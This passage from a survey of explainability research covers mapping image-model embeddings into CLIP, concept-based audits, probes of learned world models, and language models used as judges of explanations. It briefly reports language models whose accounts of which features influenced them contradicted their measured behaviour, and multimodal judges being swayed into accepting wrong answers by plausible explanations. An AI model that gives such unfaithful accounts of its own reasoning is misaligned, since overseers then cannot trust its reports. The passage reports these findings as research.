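Newer methods are also limited by the shortage of good models. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model and an image generator to improve neuron labels over several rounds, reports state-of-the-art results on vision models. It needs both of these models to cover the concept being labelled, and according to the paper, they may not do so for medical or satellite images. Dreyer and colleagues recommend choosing a checking model that suits the field, as they did for melanoma. If none exists, they suggest using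 the explained model's own embeddings, though these may organise concepts less well.

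## Can what one model has learned about the world be compared with what a foundation model knows?

A model's implicit world model is the set of relations among things that its behaviour presupposes but its outputs don't state. For example, if a classifier labels a picture "ship" only when it detects water, its behaviour presupposes that ships appear with water. In the pneumonia study, one such relation linked asthma to a lower risk of death.

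Cross-checking an implicit world model requires finding a relation in the explained model, expressing it in terms that a foundation model also uses, and checking whether the two models agree. The second step is hard when the explained model is an image classifier, because the dimensions of its embeddings have no names and don't correspond to those of CLIP's embeddings. SemanticLens addresses this by naming neurons one at a time, while the methods in this section translate the whole embedding at once.

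### Translating one embedding into another

A linear map is often enough for this translation, as Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found. They ran the ImageNet training pictures through an image model and through CLIP, which gave two embeddings of each picture. They then looked for the W and b that make this quantity as small as possible:

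(1/n) Σ ‖W f(xᵢ) + b − e(xᵢ)‖²

Here f(xᵢ) is the first model's embedding of picture i, and e(xᵢ) is CLIP's. W is a grid of numbers that mixes the entries of f(xᵢ) into a list as long as CLIP's, and b shifts the result. The formula gives the average squared distance between the translated embedding and CLIP's, so this is ordinary linear regression with several hundred outputs. Moayeri and colleagues kept the map linear because a more flexible one could change the meaning of what it translates. With this map, they can use cosine similarity to compare any phrase with the first model's embedding of a picture.

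One test of the translation used it to classify pictures by description. Vision transformers trained on ImageNet without labels reached 85% accuracy at sorting pictures into 17 broad categories. Most models were better than CLIP at recognising colours, but most were barely better than chance at recognising digits.

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in CLIP's embeddings that the map predicts. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a map that is no better than always predicting the average. A low value can mean that the explained model lacks information that CLIP has. That probably explains the poor fit on digits, since telling a 3 from an 8 is of little use on ImageNet. A low value can also mean that the model has the information in a form that a linear map cannot extract. Embedding length also affects the fit. Maps from CLIP to other models worked less well than maps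 to CLIP, because CLIP's embeddings are shorter than those of most models in the study and it is harder to predict a long embedding from a short one.

A good fit can also mislead. Suppose an embedding recorded only which of ten classes a picture belonged to. Least squares would then map every truck to the average of CLIP's truck embeddings, which is presumably closer to "metallic" than to "ears". The classifier would seem to represent trucks as metallic, although it only separates trucks from other classes and the association with "metallic" comes from CLIP. Differences within a class are better evidence of what the classifier represents. When Moayeri and colleagues ranked pictures of American lobsters by similarity to "red food", uncooked lobsters came last, so the embeddings held more information than the class. Moayeri and colleagues give examples of this but do not measure how often it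 happens.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same map to explain single predictions in words. A language model and a vision-language model supply the candidate phrases, which are meant to be plausible for the predicted class. An unexpected reason, such as the copyright tag on the horse photographs, can therefore appear in an explanation only if one of those two models supplies it.

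### Testing stated rules

A translated embedding can be tested against rules about the world. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, write such rules in a small formal language. One example is:

if the model predicts "truck", then strength(metallic) > strength(ears)

The strength of a concept is the cosine similarity between the translated embedding and CLIP's embedding of the concept, averaged over several captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". Comparing the strengths of two concepts avoids choosing a cut-off above which a picture counts as metallic.

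The explained model was a ResNet18, a small image classifier, with 96.7% accuracy on RIVAL10. This dataset has about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, and people marked which of 18 attributes each picture shows. Mangal and colleagues called an attribute relevant to a class if it appeared in more than 70% of the training pictures of that class. For trucks, the relevant attributes were wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text. Pairing each of these with each of the 12 irrelevant attributes gave 72 rules for trucks, and the total for all ten classes was 522. As in the ox audit, people decided what belongs to the class, here through their annotations.

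The map to CLIP had an R² of 0.786. On test pictures of trucks, all the rules held often except those that involved text. The results were similar when Mangal and colleagues applied the rules to CLIP's own embeddings. They used these success rates to check the map, because sensible rules should hold if the map is good. But the same rates can't also show that the classifier is sound. If "wheels > ears" fails on a truck, the error could be in either the classifier or the map, and even if the rule holds, the map may have added the wheels based on the class alone.

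The ResNet classified one picture of a plane as a ship, while CLIP classified it correctly. When the researchers translated the ResNet's embedding and gave it to CLIP's classifier, the classifier also labelled it a ship. This shows that the map is imperfect, as the researchers say. For an audit, though, it is useful that the translation preserved the ResNet's mistake, because a perfect map would turn every ResNet embedding into CLIP's own, and the concept strengths would then be the same for both models.

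Mangal and colleagues also tried to prove rules instead of testing them on pictures. They built a box from the lowest and highest value of each number in the embeddings of pictures that the ResNet classified as trucks. A solver then searched the box for a point that the ResNet would label "truck" but that broke the rule. If no such point exists, the rule holds everywhere in the box. The rules held only in small regions, and a few of the boxes without violations contained a single point. Many points in a larger box correspond to no possible picture, so a violation there may not matter.

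### Which concepts are enough for a prediction?

A rule about trucks shows which concepts are present in an embedding, but the classifier may ignore them. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, test whether concepts affect the prediction by erasing them from the embedding. They look for two kinds of set:

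- A sufficient set keeps the prediction unchanged even if every other concept is erased. (The paper calls this an abductive explanation.)
- A contrastive set changes the prediction when its concepts are erased and all others are kept.

Both must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside them would do.

Suppose a model classifies a picture as a ship, and the sufficient sets are {harbour} and {hull, sea}. The prediction does not change if only harbour is erased, because hull and sea are still sufficient together, or if only hull and sea are erased, because harbour is sufficient alone. Changing the prediction requires breaking both sets by erasing harbour and at least one of hull and sea. The contrastive sets are therefore {harbour, hull} and {harbour, sea}.

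Conversely, a sufficient set must contain at least one concept from every contrastive set. Otherwise, someone could erase a whole contrastive set and leave the sufficient set intact. The minimal sets that meet this condition are harbour alone, which is in both contrastive sets, and hull together with sea. Each set of one kind is thus a minimal "hitting set" of the other kind, meaning that it shares at least one member with every set of the other kind and would no longer do so if any of its members were removed.

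One of the search algorithms uses this link to avoid testing every subset of concepts, which would be infeasible for 300 concepts because they have 2³⁰⁰ subsets. It picks a smallest set that contains at least one concept from every contrastive set found so far, and tests whether that set is sufficient. If it is, the algorithm removes any unnecessary concepts and records the result as a sufficient set. If it isn't, erasing everything outside the set has changed the prediction, so the algorithm shrinks the erased concepts to a new contrastive set.

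To save time, the algorithms also assume that restoring an erased concept never moves a prediction away from the original class. Canizales and colleagues tested this by adding random concepts to supposedly sufficient sets. The prediction stayed the same in 99% of checks on one group of pictures, but in only 53% on another group, which showed rivers that a ResNet18 had misclassified as annual crops. Canizales and colleagues prove that the minimal contrastive sets are correct even when the assumption fails, but the sufficient sets have no such guarantee. Some are sufficient only while most other concepts stay erased.

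### How to erase a concept

Concepts overlap in CLIP's space, so removing one can weaken another. The erasure method that Canizales and colleagues introduce makes the smallest change to an embedding that sets the erased concepts' scores to zero and leaves the other scores alone:

r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t), where G = CᵀC

Here z is the original embedding and r is the edited one. Each column of C is the direction of one concept, so Cᵀz lists the current concept scores. The list t holds the target scores, and G⁺, a generalised inverse of G, corrects for overlap between concepts.

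For example, in a space with two dimensions, let "sea" be (1, 0), "harbour" (0.6, 0.8) and the picture (0.4, 0.7). The picture scores 0.4 for sea and 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.8 for harbour. Setting the picture's first number to zero would reduce the sea score to 0, but it would also reduce the harbour score to 0.56. The formula instead gives (0, 1), which scores 0 for sea and still 0.8 for harbour.

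The researchers compared this method with two older ones. SPLiCE rebuilds an embedding from a few concepts and leaves out the unwanted concept. LEACE changes embeddings so that no linear classifier can detect that concept.

Whichever method they use, they have to translate the edited embedding back into the explained model's own space, because the model's last layer can only make predictions from embeddings in that space. Moayeri and colleagues found that linear maps work less well in this direction. To check the translation to CLIP and back, Canizales and colleagues trained separate detectors for a few concepts. On one set of pictures, the detector for horns gave an average score of 0.77 on the ResNet18's original embeddings, 0.65 after translation both ways, and 0.42 when they erased horns before translating back. For VGG19, a larger version of VGG-16, the scores were 0.99, 0.44 and 0.28.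 So translation lowered VGG19's score more than erasure did, and erasure didn't completely remove horns from either model's embeddings.

### What the searches found

Canizales and colleagues examined five models: CLIP itself, used as a classifier, and a ResNet18 and a VGG19 for each of two datasets, RIVAL10 and EuroSAT. EuroSAT has 27,000 satellite images of ten types of land, such as rivers, pasture and annual crops. They grouped pictures by outcome, for example all deer that a model classified correctly, or all trucks that it misclassified. Each model had a vocabulary of 150 to 300 concepts.

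A single picture could have hundreds of explanations or more, but for most groups, ten or fewer were enough to cover every picture. The table lists some concepts that were often sufficient on their own, with the share of correctly classified pictures for which each was sufficient.

| Model | Pictures | Sufficient concept | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Frogs | reptile | 94% |
| CLIP | Deer | hunting | 74% |
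| ResNet18 | Cars | taxi | 86% |
| ResNet18 | Annual crops | plate | 99% |
| VGG19 | Cats | milk | 57% |
| VGG19 | Annual crops | jacket | 88% |

"Taxi" makes sense for cars. "Reptile" is close for frogs, although frogs are amphibians. "Jacket" makes no sense for a field seen from space, and the VGG probably did not detect one. The search could only return the nearest words in its vocabulary, which came from captions of everyday photographs and so may have lacked the right words for satellite images. CLIP's explanations for annual crops were also strange, including "fairy" and "coal". Canizales and colleagues point out that users can supply a specialist vocabulary instead.

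The tests may also produce odd results. Showing that "plate" alone is sufficient requires erasing the other 299 concepts. What remains may be unlike the embedding of any real picture, but the last layer still assigns it to one of the ten classes.

Some explanations include the absence of a concept. One explanation for ships combined "bay" with a negative score for "velvet". Canizales and colleagues suggest that the absence of velvet rules out horses, because "bay" can also mean a horse's colour. This interpretation is ingenious, but they describe no test of it. A similar explanation for deer is easier to believe. It combined "rack", a word for antlers, with a negative score for "industrial".

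### Who decided what was relevant?

Canizales and colleagues sorted the explanations into three groups to judge whether the models relied on sensible concepts. An explanation is fully plausible if every concept marked as present is relevant to the class and every concept marked as absent is irrelevant. It is fully implausible if every present concept is irrelevant and every absent one is relevant. All other explanations are partly plausible. The paper shows the share of each group in charts but gives no figures in the text. Plausible explanations outnumbered implausible ones, but a "significant proportion" were only partly plausible. For example, one of the most common explanations for CLIP's correct classification of ships combined the concepts boat, wreck, sea and sausage.

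A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, decided which concepts were relevant. Its instructions defined a concept as relevant if "its presence provides useful information about the class", and gave "wet" as an example for ships. However, the paper's discussion of the results lists water in pictures of ships as a typical spurious concept. Water is relevant under the instructions' definition, because its presence makes a ship more likely.

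Every shortcut meets that standard. Palm trees carried information about oxen in ImageNet, and the metal token carried information about pneumonia. A judge that follows the instructions literally would call both relevant, so the share of explanations rated plausible may understate how much the models depend on shortcuts. For misclassified pictures, the instructions allow any concept associated with the true or the predicted class. If a model mistakes a truck for a car because of the concept "taxi", the explanation counts as plausible even though it describes a mistake.

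CLIP generally had the highest share of plausible explanations, with ResNet close behind and VGG last. The method favours CLIP because CLIP also supplied the concepts, so its embeddings needed no translation from another model's space. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with text embeddings of the class names, and the researchers made the concept embeddings the same way. Embeddings of related words tend to lie close together, so erasing "hunting" is likely to lower the score for "deer" directly. CLIP's explanations are therefore plausible partly because of how it arranges words, regardless of what it relies on in the picture.

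VGG had the opposite disadvantage, since translation degraded its embeddings the most. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that VGG's low plausibility may come from the maps and not from the model. Repeating the experiment with concepts from several vision-language models would make the comparison fairer and show whether the ranking stays the same.

Another experiment gives a further reason for caution. The researchers used an image generator to remove the concepts in contrastive sets from the pictures themselves. For example, they removed the sea and freight from pictures of ships, leaving a white background. Erasing these concepts from the embeddings had changed the predictions, but 96% of the edited pictures kept their original class. The researchers found that the embeddings of the edited pictures still contained the removed concepts.

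They conclude that image encoders infer concepts from context, so that a ship on a white background still suggests the sea. Alternatively, CLIP's direction for "sea" may partly represent ships. Erasing it would then damage the ship as well as the water, which would explain why the prediction changed. On either reading, a contrastive set that contains "sea" doesn't show that the classifier depends on visible water, and the edited pictures suggest that it usually doesn't.

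### Comparing a model with the laws of physics

CLIP's idea of a ship is not an official definition, so a disagreement with CLIP doesn't show which model is wrong. What a model has learned about orbits, however, can be compared with a law that physicists already know. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that predicts the movements of planets has also learned why they move that way. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from their geometric shape before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity that applies to much else.

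The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force of gravity on a planet. If the model already represented orbits in terms of masses and distances, it should have learned this quickly, because the force follows from them:

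F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In our solar system, the model was given the true force at 1% of the points and predicted the rest badly. In a larger experiment, Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula that fits a set of predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass.

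The task could have been impossible, because almost nothing about a planet's own mass can be inferred from its orbit. The researchers allowed for this by giving the model two true force values for every test orbit, after which only the distance varied. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses and again got a meaningless formula. As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar known cases. The same program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

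The general version of this test, called an inductive bias probe, needs a description of the state of the world behind each input, such as the position of every piece on a game board, but not a famous formula. The researchers train the model on many small invented tasks whose answers depend only on that state. A model that represents the state should give the same answer to two inputs with the same state, and often give different answers when the states differ.

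The probe was applied to models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. It tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, which suggests that it had learned little about the board beyond what the training task required. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up on the orbit experiment, notes that the reason for the transformer's failure in that experiment was still unclear and tries to find it.

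Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three leading language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions over 450 time steps, along with ten true force values, and had to predict the rest. The models were not told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions were poor, although the training data of such models contains plenty of text about gravity. A model that can state a law may therefore not apply it when nobody names the subject. This matters for cross-checking because a foundation model's answer may depend on whether it is asked for a rule or given a case.

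### Agreement or truth?

Testing models against ground truth can catch errors they share, which comparing them with each other can miss. For example, two transformers trained on the same orbits might both predict positions perfectly without having learned a law of gravity, and comparing their predictions would not reveal this. Similarly, if a classifier and CLIP both link ships to harbours, this shows that they have learned a similar relation, but not that the relation is a good reason to call something a ship.

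Most subjects have no equation to serve as a reference, but a foundation model can supply relations between thousands of ordinary things, such as ships and harbours or cats and milk. An auditor can then investigate where the two models disagree. Vafa and colleagues describe their probe as limited because someone must specify the world model to test. They had to guess that the Othello models grouped boards by legal moves before they could check it. Canizales and colleagues' search of a general vocabulary found "milk" for cats without anyone having suspected the link, but whether the VGG responds to milk in a picture still needs to be tested.

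## Can a language model judge whether a model's reason makes sense?

The inputs of a loan or hospital model usually have names, such as income or age, so its explanations don't need to be translated through CLIP. Someone can rewrite an explanation as a statement, ask a language model whether the statement agrees with what is known about lending or medicine, and send the disagreements to a person. Most of this is easy to automate, but it is harder to decide how to word the statement and what to conclude from the answer.

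### From a list of scores to a question

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 34% chance of defaulting on a loan, when the average for all applicants is 10%. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, divides the difference of 24 percentage points among the features. It reveals the applicant's features to the model one at a time, records how far each one moves the prediction, and averages over every possible order:

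φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here φᵢ is the share of feature i, n is the number of features, and f(S) is the model's prediction given only the features in the set S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. If adding missed payments raised the predicted risk by 10 points in half of the orders and by 14 in the other half, their share would be 12 points.

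The checker then gives its own expectation for each feature, and a program compares the two.

| Applicant's feature | Share of the predicted risk | Checker's expectation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed two payments last year | +12 points | Raises the risk | Accept |
| Lives in a poor district | +6 points | Raises the risk | Accept |
| Applied at 3 a.m. | +4 points | No clear effect | Ask a credit analyst |
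| Has a high income | +2 points | Lowers the risk | Ask a credit analyst |

The analyst might find that loan size isn't among the model's inputs, and that people with high incomes ask for larger loans. In that case the model accurately reflects a pattern in its data, as with the asthma rule, but the bank should probably add loan size as an input. The language model doesn't flag the district, although that may be the feature that most needs checking.

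Turning scores into sentences can lose information. "High income raises the risk" sounds false, while "among applicants with similar payment records, high income goes with a slightly higher risk" gives a reader reason to look for the cause. Leaving out features loses more. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines a credit-risk model whose explanations were given to a language model as a list of four features. Those four carried 72.3% of the total attribution on average, so the prompt left out over a quarter of the explanation. The ranking of features also depends on the explanation method. Owning a home ranked first of 17 features under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. A checker could therefore approve or reject the same credit model depending on which list it received.

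Another option is to give the language model the whole list of SHAP values at once. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. In one task, the model being explained predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. Llama's instructions were to rate how reasonable the SHAP values were from 1 to 5, list by number any features whose values looked unjustified, and ignore the prediction itself. Scores below 3 counted as low quality. A full list lets the language model consider how features fit together. For someone who has to investigate, the flagged features are more useful than the score.

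### Ten claims about COVID-19

Badenes-Olmedo, García-Cuesta and colleagues ran an early direct test in *Leveraging Large Language Models (LLMs) as Domain Experts in a Validation Process*, a paper for a Spanish conference in September 2024. They took ten claims about what raises the risk of dying of COVID-19 from a clinical study of 1,331 patients, 233 of whom had died. Seven claims came from a Cox model, a standard regression for survival times, and three from testing one variable at a time. When the researchers applied SHAP to a neural network trained on the same data, it also picked out one of those three, about hypertension.

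The researchers turned each claim into a question of the same form, such as "Does hypertension mean an increased risk of death from COVID-19?" Four language models answered every question ten times. One prompt allowed only "yes" or "no", and another also allowed "controversy". The researchers expected "yes" to seven questions and "controversy" to three about treatments whose benefit was disputed. The answers never changed between repetitions, although the justifications did.

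| Language model | Expected "yes" answers given, yes/no prompt | Expected "yes" answers given, three options | Disputed claims recognised, three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral Large | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 6 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 3 |

The two best models scored well, but no claim on the list had "no" as its expected answer. A program that always printed "yes" would also have scored seven out of seven in the first column, and one that always printed "controversy" would have scored three out of three in the last. Llama 2 answered "controversy" to eight of the ten questions. When that option was available, none of the four models answered "no". The expected answers also came partly from the explanations under test, so some of the agreement is circular.

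A checker can easily fill a gap in the reason it is judging. One question was whether "oxygen saturation" on arrival meant a higher risk of death, with no mention that the danger lies in low saturation. All four models answered "yes" under the first prompt, and three still did under the second. They presumably read the phrase as "low oxygen saturation". That is helpful in conversation, but in an audit it would hide the fact that a model had learned the relation backwards.

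The most informative claim was that patients who did not receive hydroxychloroquine were more likely to die. The Cox model had found this pattern, but other studies contradicted it and the World Health Organization did not recommend the drug. Perhaps patients who died soon after arriving had no time to receive the drug, which would produce the pattern even if the drug did nothing. When they had to answer "yes" or "no", all four language models answered "no". So they could reject a statistical result that conflicted with the medical literature, at least when the dispute was famous.

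These four language models are much weaker than current ones, and a newer model would probably give more of the expected answers. But the test contains no bad reasons, so it still couldn't show whether the newer model would reject them.

### When the reason is wrong but reads well

A stricter test would give the checker deliberately corrupted explanations, for example with the scores shuffled among the features. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, did something similar with questions about pictures. Their judges were 14 language models that accept images. Each judge saw a picture, such as a medical scan or chart, with a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the answer fixed and changed only the explanation attached to it.

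The judges rejected an average of 42.4% of the wrong answers without an explanation, 29.7% with a short, ordinary justification, and 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning. Explanations built on 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, didn't lower the rejection rate any more than ordinary ones did. Judges accepted answers they had previously rated "definitely incorrect" in 36–39% of cases when a plausible explanation was added.

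The judges also stopped rejecting as many correct answers, which fell from 23.3% to 12.6% with an ordinary justification. Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate two possible effects. In these formulas, W is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R is the share of right answers that it rejects:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. For the average rates above, d′ is 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations mainly made the judges accept more answers, both right and wrong, and barely changed their ability to tell the two apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so accuracy alone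 would not have revealed the change.

The researchers also attached explanations that belonged to other questions in the same subject area. All 14 judges became more likely to reject answers, and the rejection rate for correct answers rose by 30.7 percentage points. So the judges do process the explanations and can detect one that doesn't fit the question, but they miss coherent explanations of something false. An explanation with shuffled feature scores probably falls between these two cases, since it would still be about a loan but would contain odd claims.

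Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions. They rejected more wrong answers when plausible explanations were present, with increases of 2 to 6 points for Gemini and 6 to 11 points for Luna, although Luna was misled on a separate dataset. Warning the judges or having them solve the problem first helped only to a limited extent, which varied between models. For the loan model, these results are a reason to ask the checker which way income should affect the risk before showing it what the model did, and to leave out any prose that makes the model's reasoning sound sensible.

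Many systems add that kind of prose because few people can read a table of SHAP values. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps. The study used a model that predicted a household's weekly electricity use, because anyone can reason about heating and holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP values into short texts of a kind that had scored highly for plausibility and coherence in an earlier study. The same two language models then estimated how far off each prediction was by choosing one of four ranges.

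The judges chose the right range 41.7% of the time when they had the SHAP values and the model's overall error figures, and 39.2% when they also had the text. The difference is not statistically significant. Always choosing the same range would have been right 48% of the time, because 29 of the 60 predictions fell in one range. The texts didn't improve accuracy on any of the study's five tasks, and they seem to have made the judges worse at one of them, noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having a text raised the judges' confidence regardless of its content.

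### What language models know about causes

To recognise an odd reason, a checker needs to know which things affect which. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested whether language models know this in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023). They gave the models the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. The best model scored 97% on the Tübingen pairs, a standard benchmark, 13 points above the best earlier method. The language models had only the variables' names, whereas earlier methods used only the measurements. The researchers also found that the models had memorised much of the benchmark's published table.

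Matej Zečević and colleagues (2023) raise a deeper objection in *Causal Parrots*. They argue that a language model can answer such questions because its training text already contains the answers, so it repeats statements about causes without being able to work causes out. This is often good enough for an audit. A checker can rely on its training text to know that missed payments are a bad sign, just as an analyst may know it from a textbook. The objection matters when the training text is misleading or lacks the relevant facts, which is common with the patterns that most need checking. The asthma rule was such a case, since few texts would have described how those hospitals treated asthmatics.

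Later tests kept models from relying on familiar facts. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Zhijing Jin and colleagues replaced real variables with letters, described which of them were correlated, and asked whether a causal claim followed. All 17 models they tested did little better than chance. Further training helped, but the gains largely disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Haoang Chi and colleagues wrote causal questions from material published too recently for the models to have seen much of it, and the models scored well below their results on older benchmarks. Newer models reason far better than the ones in both studies, so these scores are weak evidence of what a current checker can work out.

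Better reasoning doesn't supply missing information, however. A checker given only the word "income" has no information about who applied to this bank or how the bank recorded their income. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), language models classified financial records directly, and the researchers compared each feature's effect with its effect in LightGBM, a standard model trained on the data. The language models and LightGBM agreed on whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down only 50–60% of the time, when chance is 50%. The language models' own accounts of which features influenced them also sometimes contradicted their measured behaviour. The paper attributes this to "lexical priors", meaning expectations that come from the name of a feature.

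A cross-check stops being useful if it finds disagreements for almost half of the features, because a reviewer would then have too many features to examine. Giving the checker a description of each feature, its units and how the data were produced should reduce false alarms. Swapping two feature names while keeping the scores in place would show how much the checker relies on the names.

### Agreement with people, and with other language models

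No one has a list of all sensible reasons, so researchers usually score a judge by comparing its ratings with human ones. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5.4, which rated explanations from five common methods, including SHAP and LIME, on eight qualities such as clarity and usefulness for decisions. Plausibility was not one of them, but the study shows what such ratings can and cannot measure.

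Forty-eight people and GPT-5.4 rated four explanations of a model that predicts which customers will leave a telephone company, scoring each explanation on eight qualities. Across the resulting 32 points, the average ratings from people and from GPT-5.4 had a rank correlation of 0.693, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Part of this correlation may come from both giving higher marks for some qualities than for others, such as clarity over transparency, rather than from agreeing about which explanation is better. Within single qualities, the correlations ranged from −0.894 for usefulness in decisions to 1.000 for simplicity, but none is reliable because each is based on only four explanations.

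Specialist subjects are harder. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) had language models judge whether passages picked out from cases at the European Court of Human Rights supported a predicted outcome, and compared them with a legal expert. The measure was Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two judges agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 65% of cases and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3. When they had examples of the expert's judgements, most of the language models reached a κ between 0.2 and 0.4, usually called fair agreement, on whether the passages were sufficient. There were only 30 documents, and the paper describes the figures as unreliable. The language models also often disagreed with each other about the same document.

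In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models disagree by asking five of them which sentences of a prompt had most influenced a sentence in the reply. They then checked whether one model's first choice was among the sentences to which another gave its two highest scores. On ordinary questions and answers, this happened in 49–85% of cases, depending on the pair of models. On short biographies written from lists of facts, where the right source should be easier to find, it happened in 44–81% of cases for four of the models. Three open models, Gemma, Llama and Mistral, agreed with each other more than with Gemini. Models may also agree because they share an error, so a majority vote among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

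People also disagree when they rate explanations. Stradiotti and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 1,050 explanations of a model that predicts the probability of scoring, and some explanations received both a 1 and a 5. They removed careless participants and then every explanation on which the ratings varied too much, which left 718. A judge compared only with those 718 would look better than one compared with everything people had rated, because the filtering removed the hard cases.

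### Why agreement is no test of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that reading an explanation can't show whether it is faithful, and this is true even when two readers agree. If a classifier rejects a loan because of the hour of the application and an explanation method wrongly attributes the rejection to missed payments, a credit analyst and a language model may both believe the explanation.

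One of the eight questions in Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues' study asked how closely the explanation reflected the model's real reasoning. GPT-5.4's answers followed the human ratings fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.800 across four explanations. The researchers also tested the explained models themselves by removing the features that SHAP or LIME had ranked highest, one after another, and measuring how much the output changed. A faithful ranking should produce a large change. The correlation between this measure and GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings was −0.127, so the ratings were almost unrelated to the test result.

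The method that produced the explanation accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings, with SHAP rated highest. The prompt named the method, and GPT-5.4 had surely read that SHAP has a strong theoretical basis, so it may have rated the method's reputation. The ratings did correlate with a different measure, the stability of an explanation under small changes to the input (correlations of 0.664 to 0.749). However, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that SHAP's explanations were generally both more stable and more highly rated, which could produce this correlation even if the judge did not assess stability.

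Some rubrics leave out faithfulness. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, designed a rubric for explanations of any kind and applied it to 26,000 of them. An explanation that offers evidence passes only if the evidence is plausible and consistent with human reasoning. They dropped faithfulness to the system's workings because they considered it too specific to AI models. Leaving it out is reasonable for grading an essay or a written argument, but a good mark on such a rubric can't show that an explanation describes how the model works.

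Plausibility and faithfulness can rise together. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) compared the internal activity that mattered for a language model's answer with the activity that mattered for its explanation. Models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on this measure of faithfulness than versions without that training, and also gave more plausible explanations. This finding is about averages over models, so it doesn't help someone decide whether a particular explanation is true. Yeo and colleagues warn against taking persuasive explanations at face value.

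### Real signals that experts did not know

Even a perfect judge of plausibility could be wrong about a faithful explanation, because the explained model may have learned something that people don't know. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) searched its internal activity for concepts that human players lack. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and it was not already well represented in human games.

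Four grandmasters then solved chess positions built around these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves for some of them, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better after studying the moves. Four players are too few to measure the gain precisely, but the result suggests that the concepts were real and that people could learn them. Some of the moves went against what strong players are taught, so a checker trained on chess books might well have rated the reasons behind them as implausible.

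The disagreement was worth pursuing in this case because chess allows a quick test of whether the unusual move leads to a better position. Such tests are rare in medicine, where a new sign of disease on a scan may take years of follow-up to confirm. Until then, it looks the same as an unrecognised shortcut.

*AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) reported a more troubling case, in which neural networks predicted patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays alone, with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99. Doctors do not know how to do this. The researchers tested obvious explanations, such as body-mass index, which predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. The networks still succeeded after the researchers degraded the images so heavily that a person could hardly recognise them as X-rays.

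Before this study, a checker would probably have said that a network couldn't respond to race in an X-ray because X-rays don't show it. Anyone who trusted that answer would have dismissed the finding as an artefact of the explanation method. As in chess, the signal was real even though the reason seemed implausible, but here the discovery was a warning. A diagnostic model that can detect race might treat patients differently because of it, and nobody reading the same X-rays would notice. A signal can therefore exist even when a checker calls the reason implausible, and whether the model should use it is a separate question.
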